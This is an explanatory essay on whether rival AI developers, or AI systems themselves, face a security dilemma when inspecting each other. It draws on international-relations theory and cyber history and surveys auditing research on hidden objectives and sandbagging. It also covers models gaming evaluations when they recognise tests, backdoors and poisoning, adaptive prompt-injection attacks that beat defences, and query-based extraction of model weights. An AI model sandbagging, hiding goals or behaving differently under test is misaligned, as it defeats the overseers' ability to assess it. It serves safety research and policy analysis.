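# The cybersecurity dilemma between rival AIs: when inspection needs the access that subversion needs

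## What is the cybersecurity dilemma, and how has it been applied to AI?

The cybersecurity dilemma arises when one government breaks into another's computer networks to protect itself, for example to learn what attacks the other is preparing. The government that discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether it is defensive or preparation for an attack, because the same access would serve both purposes. If it assumes the worst and responds in kind, both governments become less safe, though neither wanted a fight. The political scientist Ben Buchanan set out the problem in a 2017 book, basing it on the security dilemma, an older idea in the study of war.

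Rival AI developers may have the same problem with each other's systems. A company or government worried about what a competitor's AI will do has a reason to inspect its training data and the infrastructure used to train it, but that access may also let it damage them. The inspector could also be another AI system. No one is known to have observed misaligned AI systems (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) inspecting one another, so the case for concern relies on theory about states, the record of hacking between them, and machine learning experiments.

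### The security dilemma

Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, named the older idea of the security dilemma. He started from what scholars of international relations call anarchy, in which groups live side by side with no authority over them. Each group fears being attacked or dominated, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which alarms the first group further. Herz was writing about a world newly divided between two atomic powers, but he thought the pattern was as old as human society.

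*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when this cycle escalates quickly and when it barely escalates. It defines a security dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbours. But Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its sea lanes open, and whatever Britain intended, any fleet that size could also raid another country's coast, cut off its trade or isolate its colonies.

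For Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends most on how much a state would lose by wrongly trusting the other side. A state that could survive a betrayal can wait for clearer evidence, but one that a surprise attack could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. Jervis also thought inspection could help when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. Being able to inspect relieves the immediate worry and gives warning of later dangers, though it can't rule out a later change in the other side's intentions. This advice works less well for computer networks, and perhaps for AI systems, because inspecting them may itself frighten the other side.

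Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is the balance between offence and defence. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This depends partly on cost and partly on timing. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, arms races settle down, because each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one. If striking first gives an advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that nobody intended. In 1914 Europe's leaders believed that striking first would give them an advantage, and they learned otherwise from trenches and machine guns only after the war had begun.

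The other variable is whether preparations to defend look different from preparations to attack. Fixed fortifications, for example, can hold ground but cannot advance on a neighbour. Jervis thought the dilemma nearly disappears where states can protect themselves by such means, whereas an advantage for the defence only makes it milder. He combined the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

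| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. States that want only to keep what they have must behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is milder, and states can often find security policies that do not clash. Jervis put most of history here. |
| **They can be told apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors, and get some warning. | Doubly stable. Aggressors give themselves away by what they build, and attacking rarely pays. |

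Offensive and defensive weapons are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to separate them, without success. Jervis's example of submarines carrying nuclear missiles comes closest to the problem of inspecting a rival's AI. He considered them good defensive weapons because they could survive a first strike and retaliate but were poor at destroying the other side's submarines. But to be confident that its own submarines were safe, a state had to study how to find submarines, and whatever it learned would also help it hunt the other side's.

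Scholars still argue over how much the two variables matter. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. He prefers structural realism, which explains what states do mainly by the absence of any authority above them, to theories based on offence and defence. If he is right, finding a clearly defensive way to inspect a rival would reduce competition less than Jervis's table implies.

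### Buchanan's argument about hacking

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) applied the idea to computer networks. His argument starts with the attacker and is based on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and on forensic reports of known break-ins.

Unlike a missile, which a country can build at home and ship abroad when needed, a cyber weapon has to fit its target. As Buchanan describes it, the operators usually need access to the target system beforehand to survey it, and they sometimes test their code on a replica. This takes time, and the result is hard to use against anything else. A state that wants the option of a cyber attack, for deterrence or as a contingency, therefore has to break in long before it decides to attack. Kello (2017), reviewing Buchanan's book in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, highlights the American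 operation Nitro Zeus. Early in the Obama administration, US hackers broke into Iran's financial, transport and air-defence systems and targeted its Fordo nuclear site, in case diplomacy over uranium enrichment failed.

A less obvious claim is that defenders also gain from breaking in. In the 2000s, the NSA was defending American networks against a group of Chinese hackers it called BYZANTINE CANDOR, and its defenders asked the agency's own hackers for help. According to Buchanan, the NSA's hackers first got into the infrastructure the Chinese group used to route its operations, then into five of the computers it used to launch them. There they found information about the group's future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, and the source code of its new tools. The NSA could pass such material to automated systems that filter traffic on the networks it protects.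 By 2011, it was blocking 28 major categories of threat this way. It once foresaw and stopped an intrusion aimed at four senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Kello adds that networks are worse than other domains in this respect because a government has to get deep inside an enemy's systems, and stay there, to assess what the enemy can do in cyberspace. By contrast, it can count the enemy's troops from a satellite.

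In his third step, Buchanan takes the perspective of whoever finds the intruder and argues that every intrusion into an important network is threatening, whatever its purpose. His best evidence is that the attacks that wiped data at the oil company Aramco, at Sony and at the Sands casino company each needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does, and possibly less. An intruder who came to gather information can also keep a foothold for later operations, or learn how the victim makes decisions. Buchanan concedes that states have long tolerated spying, and that a network intrusion is not an invasion in the way that stationing troops on foreign soil would be. But unlike most traditional spies, a network intruder can sometimes shut down what it is spying on.

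Buchanan finds the usual remedies for the security dilemma weak in cyberspace. Policymakers widely believe that attackers have the upper hand in networks. Offence and defence are also hard to tell apart, because patching and monitoring everything costs too much, so a government that wants effective, affordable defence ends up breaking into other people's networks. Buchanan therefore places cyberspace in the most dangerous corner of Jervis's table. Restraint is also difficult to show. A general can visibly pull tanks back from a border, but a hacking unit that reveals a capability loses it, since the other side will fix the vulnerability. According to Kello, states in the classic dilemma doubted each other's intentions but had a fair idea of each other's forces, while in cyberspace they lack reliable knowledge of either. Code has almost no physical presence, so an arms-control agreement about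 it is hard to verify.

Buchanan answers three objections. The first is that nobody can tell who is behind an intrusion. He replies that well-equipped states often can, and that when they cannot, they have a motive to break into the suspects' networks to find out. The second is that cyberattacks do not threaten a state's existence. He replies that states respond to many lesser threats. The third is that capabilities are so unequal that discovering one more intrusion barely changes how afraid a state is. He replies that evenly matched states still face the dilemma, and that rich states have reason to fear weaker ones.

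His own remedies are modest. States should improve their basic defences, so that fewer intrusions succeed and more intruders get thrown out. They should build trust with particular rivals. They can also make unilateral concessions, such as telling a software maker about a flaw they might have exploited, so that the maker can fix it for everyone. And they should decide how they will respond to intrusions and make that known. These steps make a discovered break-in less alarming without requiring either side to stop breaking in.

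The documents strongly support the claim that states intrude for defence and benefit from doing so. There is less evidence that discovering an intrusion leads to escalation, and some scholars doubt that it often does. *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018) raises other difficulties. Rebecca Slayton denies that offence has a general advantage in cyberspace and says that the balance depends on which two adversaries are compared. Nina Kollars points out that skilled hackers move in and out of government work, so a victim may not know whether a state ordered the intrusion, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. She suspects that this uncertainty may make states slower to escalate. It is also relevant to AI, where private companies own many of the systems that a state might want to examine.

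### Hoffman's version for machine learning

*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) applies the cybersecurity dilemma to machine learning. Hoffman wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and a network's behavior depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Someone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the system. The training pipeline consists of the data, code and machines used to produce the weights.

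Read access is the ability to see a system's weights, data or code, and write access is the ability to change them. People who study attacks on these systems also distinguish between black-box and white-box access. Someone with black-box access sees only the system's inputs and outputs, as a chatbot customer does, while someone with white-box access also sees its weights and internal workings.

Some attacks need no write access. An adversarial input, for example, is designed to make a model behave wrongly. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered an image of a turtle so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a model, which had otherwise classified the image perfectly, labelled it a rifle. Other attacks go through the pipeline. Data poisoning plants material in the training data, such as malicious files labelled as harmless, so that the finished model has a flaw. A backdoor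 is a planted flaw that stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. Poisoning is one way to insert a backdoor, and in one demonstration that Hoffman cites, researchers did this by tampering with one percent of the training data.

Hoffman wrote about states that defend their networks with machine learning. He had in mind programs that sort malicious files from harmless ones, and programs that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. More speculatively, he imagined systems that would rearrange a network and lay decoys during an attack. He made two assumptions, which he called debatable. The first was that machine learning would deliver sophisticated, automated defences at scale, at least for powers such as the United States and China. The second was that existing findings about attacking machine-learning systems would continue to apply to the methods then in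 use. He did not estimate how likely either was, and he called the result a "possible worst-case scenario".

Under those assumptions, an attacker facing a machine-learning defence has to find a specific flaw in it. Sometimes this is easy. Researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber used publicly accessible information to work out how Cylance's antivirus product classified files, and found strings of characters that could disguise almost any malicious file as harmless. Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and said it had fixed the flaw. A defence ministry's system would be harder to study because it is not for sale. An attacker without inside knowledge can build a substitute model and hope that what fools it also fools the target, or can send test inputs to the real system and risk detection. According to Hoffman, full knowledge of the model makes the attack a relatively straightforward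 optimisation problem. The surest way to get that knowledge may be to break into the place where the defender trains the system and steal the data or the model.

An attacker's other reason to get in early is sabotage. A competent defender will be watching a system already in use, so the system may be easier to sabotage during development. Many developers adapt a model that someone else has trained, and a backdoor in the original can survive in the adapted versions. The attacker could therefore go through a contractor or an open-source project to get into a network it could not reach directly.

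Defenders have a different problem, because nobody can patch a trained model the way a programmer patches a bug. The developer has to retrain it on examples of the deception, which may leave it more open to other deceptions. Hoffman cites a team that broke 13 proposed defences meant to withstand attackers who adapt, though he notes that the field may simply be young. But if no defence can withstand every attack, defenders have to choose which attacks to prepare for, and to choose well they need to know what a particular adversary will do. Breaking into the adversary's network would tell them. They might also find the malware itself, which they could then block by ordinary means without retraining the model. They could even probe a third country's defences to extract a better model and copy it.

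So each side has a reason to get into the other's systems ahead of time. Hoffman sees this feeding escalation in three ways. First, information about the opponent becomes more valuable, as in poker, where the best move depends on the other player's hand, and states become more afraid of knowing less than their rivals. Second, intrusions happen earlier. If the only way to defeat a defence is to sabotage it before anyone switches it on, a state has to act on threats that may be years off, and it needs less suspicion to justify a break-in. Third, offence and defence become even harder to tell apart. If merely interacting with a system could give an attacker what it needs, the system's owner may treat any interaction as preparation for an attack. Hoffman's example is a state that enters a training environment only to copy a defensive model for its own use. The owner sees that someone has had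 access to the model and must fear that the intruder now knows how to beat it.

These loops run in peacetime. Hoffman expects worse in a crisis, because a state that has just found an intruder in its training environment may have no quick way to learn whether the intruder discovered a fatal flaw, or to test the defence. The attacker's knowledge also becomes outdated each time the defender retrains, which tempts the attacker to use it while it still works. In a footnote, Hoffman allows that the opposite could happen. If attacks on unfamiliar systems take a long time to prepare, states cannot retaliate with them immediately, which may reduce tensions.

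Hoffman argues that better security for machine learning would not resolve the dilemma. With robust defences, defenders would not need to know attackers' plans, but attackers could no longer count on finding a flaw later and would have more reason to get into the development process early. If security stays poor, attackers can manage without early intrusions, but defenders feel more pressure to find out what attackers are planning. Hoffman also recommends treating a threat to the secrecy of a model or its data as a threat to the model's reliability, because inside knowledge makes attacks so much easier. This advice applies well beyond network defence, and it implies that read access is dangerous even without write access.

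### The argument for rival AI systems

In Hoffman's report, the machine-learning system is a security measure. A state that fears a rival's AI, by contrast, worries about what the AI itself will do, which changes what a defensive intruder wants. Hoffman's defender mostly wants the other side's malware and plans, while his attacker wants the other side's model. Such a state would want the model for defensive reasons. To reassure itself, it would study the same weights an attacker would study to find a way in. If the dilemma applies to rival AIs at all, it could be more severe than in the cases Buchanan and Hoffman considered.

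Four terms help to state the argument. The inspector is the side that examines an AI system, with permission or without, and the host is the side whose system it is. Probing is examination without the host's consent, from outside by sending queries or from inside by breaking in. Subversion is covertly making the host's system fail, misbehave or serve someone else. The argument then has four premises:

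1. Inspection needs inside access. An inspector cannot find out what he needs to know about a rival's AI from its outward behaviour alone.
2. Inside access enables subversion. What an inspector must see or touch to do the job would also let him attack the system or alter it.
3. The host cannot tell which is intended. When it discovers the access, it has no reliable way to separate checking from preparation for an attack.
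4. The host responds in ways that leave both sides worse off, for example by probing back, hiding more or striking first.

The conclusion needs all four premises. If queries from outside could settle what a rival's AI will do, nobody would have to break in. If an inspector could have read access that was useless to an attacker, the host would lose little by granting it. Experiments can test these first two premises, which are about technology. The last two are about how people, governments and perhaps machines behave when they find someone in their systems. Buchanan's evidence covers all four premises, but for computer networks. For AI systems, Hoffman's report supports the second premise best, with its material on how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. Its account of the other three is a forecast.

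Applying any of this to AI systems with goals of their own is an extrapolation. Herz and Jervis were writing about human groups and states, Buchanan about governments that hack, and Hoffman about models that governments use as tools. Companies and governments probing each other's AI are fairly close to those cases, but two AI systems examining each other on their own account are much less similar. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article on Jervis's theory, describes the dilemma as how states with "fundamentally compatible goals" still end up in competition and at war. Two AI systems might have goals that really conflict, and then the comparison could fail. Their suspicion of each other would be accurate, and it would be a mistake to respond with reassurance, as one would to a misunderstanding. Jervis knew this danger from the example of the 1930s, when Britain treated Hitler as a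 man with limited grievances.

Another difference could make the dilemma worse for AI systems than for states. Jervis thought states were less violent toward each other than they might be because, unlike people, they are hard to kill and can survive being cheated occasionally. An AI system whose rival gains write access to its weights could lose everything at once, including the goals it was trying to protect. If AI systems value their goals as states value their survival, which is a guess, they would be more like people than states in this respect, and waiting to see what a rival does would be riskier for them.

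## How much access does it take to find out what a rival AI will do?

How much access an inspector needs depends on what it is trying to find out. A company or government worried about a rival's AI system would want to know what the system can do, what goals it has, whether its developer is keeping to any agreement between them, and whether anyone is preparing an attack with it. The least intrusive method, sending the system queries from outside and reading the answers, helps much more with some of these questions than with others.

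Behavioral tests can show that a model has a capability but can't rule one out. If a model breaks into a test network when asked, the inspector knows it can. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose to hide an ability).

Goals are harder to discover, because a goal may affect behaviour only in certain situations, which the inspector has to think of. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings.

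Querying a rival's AI system reveals little about whether the rival is keeping an agreement to limit computing power. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres and training runs. Five of them need no permission from the suspected country: satellite and thermal imaging, energy monitoring, customs records, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. A country could evade some of these, for example by putting a data centre underground or inside a power plant. But an inspector may not need to see the AI system to detect large violations. Checking compliance with rules about training data or algorithms would require more access, such as interviews with the developer's staff, audits of training records and perhaps code reviews.

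Most evidence of a planned attack would be in the planners' messages or in records of how the developer uses its models internally. The attacker might also use a model it has never released, which outsiders cannot query. The NSA learned about Chinese hackers' future targets by getting into their computers, and someone inspecting a rival's AI might have to do something similar. The premise that inspection needs inside access is therefore weak for checking limits on computing power and stronger for checking plans and goals. Most of the experiments are about goals and hidden behaviour.

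### Queries

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives queries more weight. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such access provides concrete evidence of how the system behaves and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

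Researchers have since tested this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an early contest of this kind. The model had learned reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways its developers did not intend, and the researchers trained it further to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The contest showed that auditors can uncover a concealed objective, but one model and four teams are too few to show how often they would.

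Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They made 56 versions of an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Some versions learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained every version not to admit to its behaviour. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

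The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58 percent with the best tool, which was black-box. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as raw text, outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. One made the target write the user's side of a conversation, and the other made it continue an answer the auditor had begun. No tool for examining the model's internals did as well.

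The agent discovered the target model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers by having the model write the user's messages. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent asked how the model treated people from different laboratories. The agent detected the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, and none of the white-box tools helped.

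These results count against the premise that inspection needs inside access, but with several caveats. A rival using a public chat product may not be able to send raw text or start the model's answer for it. The gains also came mostly from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The hardest models had learned from sample conversations and then gone through the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. On those, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a behaviour planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that emerged diffusely in training.

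Queries were much less effective in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), an experiment on models with a hidden loyalty to a particular party. Five black-box techniques failed to detect the loyalty in any of the models, even when the auditors knew what condition activated it. The auditors had to know whom the model served, and even then the evidence was unclear. In conversations with Petri, an automated auditor, the models trained to be loyal showed the loyalty 40 to 70 percent of the time, but the smallest model without that training also gave loyal-looking answers 70 percent of the time. A government inspecting a competitor's AI would mainly fear loyalty to the competitor, so it would have an obvious loyalty to test for. It would have no similar clue about goals that the developer never intended.

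### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It weakens inspection by queries because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to say which kind it was reading. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model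 from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

These results show what models can do when asked whether they are being tested, but not how often they consider the question unprompted. Li and colleagues point out that models' written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often they do, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing.

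It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Other researchers have altered models' internal activity to raise or lower their awareness of tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Abdelnabi and Salem found this shifted safety-related behaviour, but that the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic suppressed stated awareness of tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

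Even if only some models game their tests, an inspector has a problem, because it can't easily tell which ones do. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. One possible remedy requires access to the model's internal activity, which a rival limited to queries doesn't have. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

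### Fine-tuning a copy

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. An inspector who can fine-tune a copy of a rival's model can try to bring out abilities that the model doesn't show when prompted.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, led by the UK AI Security Institute, that tested this. One team trained two models to sandbag and three benign ones that performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart, using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three benign ones. The sandbagging models were hard to catch partly because the first team had trained them to imitate a real, weaker model.

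In a second phase the investigators had up to 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But fine-tuning sometimes improved the benign models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

This is more encouraging than the score for a rival that wants to know what a system can do. If fine-tuning brings out the ability, the rival may not need to know whether the model was hiding it. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to bring out in their artificial sandbaggers than in a model that sandbags because of its own goals. Fine-tuning also requires write access, at least to a copy of the model.

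### Reading the weights and internal activity

An inspector that has the weights can run the model as often as it likes without the host seeing the queries. The inspector can also study the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. In principle, these could reveal something that never appears in the model's output.

In practice the results are mixed. AuditBench included sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can interpret, and activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Both helped with one model that was subtly biased against regulating AI. The agent identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle, although two black-box tools reached 15.

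The benefit of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On the easiest models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse than with chat alone. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3 percent. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

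Some of this was the agent's failure rather than the tools'. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, which were a direct clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might learn more from the same access.

Inside access looked more useful in the sandbagging contest. The investigators used probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues judged them significantly more effective than black-box methods. The results probably differ from AuditBench's because a sandbagging model that imitates a weaker one reveals little in its answers, while many of AuditBench's behaviours showed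 up in ordinary conversation. But the probes also raised false alarms, partly because of odd habits the other team had planted. A developer expecting a rival's inspection could plant such distractions too.

### Reading the training data and watching the machines

Training data shows what the developer taught and rewarded. AuditBench offers indirect evidence of its value. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers revealed this bias by reproducing the kind of user that appeared in its training data, and an inspector with the data could have looked for that pattern directly. Data and reward records can also show whether training gave a model a reason to deceive, even if nobody has yet caught it deceiving. They are less conclusive about what the model learned, since it can develop goals that no document describes.

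Checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, show when a behaviour appeared. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of evaluations rose from 20 to 80 percent over training. An inspector who saw only the finished model would have missed that change.

Inspecting a rival's hardware could show that it had trained a larger model than it had agreed to, but not what that model's goals are. Wasil and colleagues explain that an inspector could estimate how much computation a data centre has done from its energy use, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Checking individual training runs would probably require chips that log their own activity.

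### What developers have let outsiders see

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published evaluations of each other's models. This is the clearest public case of leading rivals inspecting each other by consent. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators from independent organisations, not competitors, and give them the same access as an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

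In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others working on evaluation asked for full editorial control, no payment that depended on the findings, and openness about what access each evaluator had.

Anthropic announced in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which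 METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access varies with the task and can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine their developers' control.

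Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, may ask for redactions and does not allow Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of what Altman promised.

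Even a trusted evaluator may be unable to pass on what it sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes from a separate project on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledges in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. A rival relying on such a report would have to accept METR's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them.

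Even full access might not show a rival what an AI will do. OpenAI can read its own weights, data and training records, yet it has asked Apollo Research to find out whether its models could covertly work against its intentions. No existing method reliably establishes a model's goals by examining its internals, so an inspector with full read access might still want earlier checkpoints, more records of internal use or permission to retrain a copy. Transluce's agreement allows for this to a small extent, since its staff can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A rival whose request was refused might not know whether the host was protecting a trade secret or hiding a dangerous model, and it might try to find out without permission.

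## What harm can the same access do?

The argument's second premise is that an inspector with enough access to judge a rival's AI also has enough to attack it. Experiments have measured what attackers can do with queries alone, with a private copy of a model, and with some control over its training data. But the danger of inspection also depends on what the inspector could have done anyway, and some effective attacks need only queries.

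### Queries

In one of the clearest examples, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how they trained an adversarial policy, a program that learns only to beat one particular opponent. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and queried that copy to predict replies when planning its moves, but it had no access to KataGo's weights.

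The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans. Training it took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing them. KataGo usually rated its own chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often just one move before. More calculation helped KataGo only somewhat. When it examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

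KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The retrained program no longer lost to the original adversary, but a new adversary using a variant of the ring attack won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply. Another adversary exploited an unrelated flaw that made KataGo needlessly give away two stones, and won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at a moderate level of search.

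For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues had KataGo and an adversary train against each other in turns for nine rounds. The final KataGo could usually beat every adversary it had trained against. They then trained a new adversary with less than 5 percent of the computing power spent on the defended program. It won 81 percent of games against the final KataGo, though it did worse when KataGo searched further ahead. The third defence was a Go program built on a different type of neural network, and ring attacks beat it too.

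Go should have favoured the defence, because KataGo is far stronger than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. But KataGo is public, so the attackers could run their own copy and query it as often as they liked with nobody watching, which customers of a commercial chatbot can't do.

Attackers can also get past a language model's defences without seeing its weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studies two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email. Prompt injection is more useful for subverting a rival's AI, because it can make an agent act against its own user. The attacker may not need an account with the developer, only a way to put text in front of the agent.

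Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker keeps revising to beat a particular defence, and most of these succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Against one defence, a model trained to resist injected instructions, standard attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time and adaptive attacks 96 percent.

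People did even better than an automated search. More than 500 took part in an online contest, and in the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the contestants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69 percent of the time.

These rates probably overstate what an outsider could do to a closely watched system. The attackers had ample computing power and mostly faced one defence at a time. A developer can combine several defences and close the accounts of people who seem to be probing for weaknesses. Still, the contestants had only limited information about their targets.

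Queries can also reveal facts about a model's internals that its developer keeps secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so they were probing a competitor's models, though OpenAI had agreed to it.

The method relies on a fact about how language models produce text. At each step, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. It gets these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of internal numbers by a fixed table of weights, the last layer:

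scores = W × internal numbers

If the internal list has *h* numbers, the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways, however many questions the attacker asks. With enough answers, the attacker can therefore work out *h*, the model's width, which was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. The attacker can also recover the table W, up to a mathematical transformation that queries cannot fully determine. Carlini and colleagues also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000.

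The last layer is a small part of a model, and earlier methods for extracting whole networks don't work on production language models. The attack that recovered this layer also depended on options that let users see and adjust the model's probabilities, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block it or make it more expensive. Knowing the last layer doesn't by itself let anyone make the model misbehave. But developers value this kind of secret. Anthropic, for example, withholds its models' architecture even from METR's embedded evaluators.

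Copying a model's abilities is a bigger commercial concern. One way to do it is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

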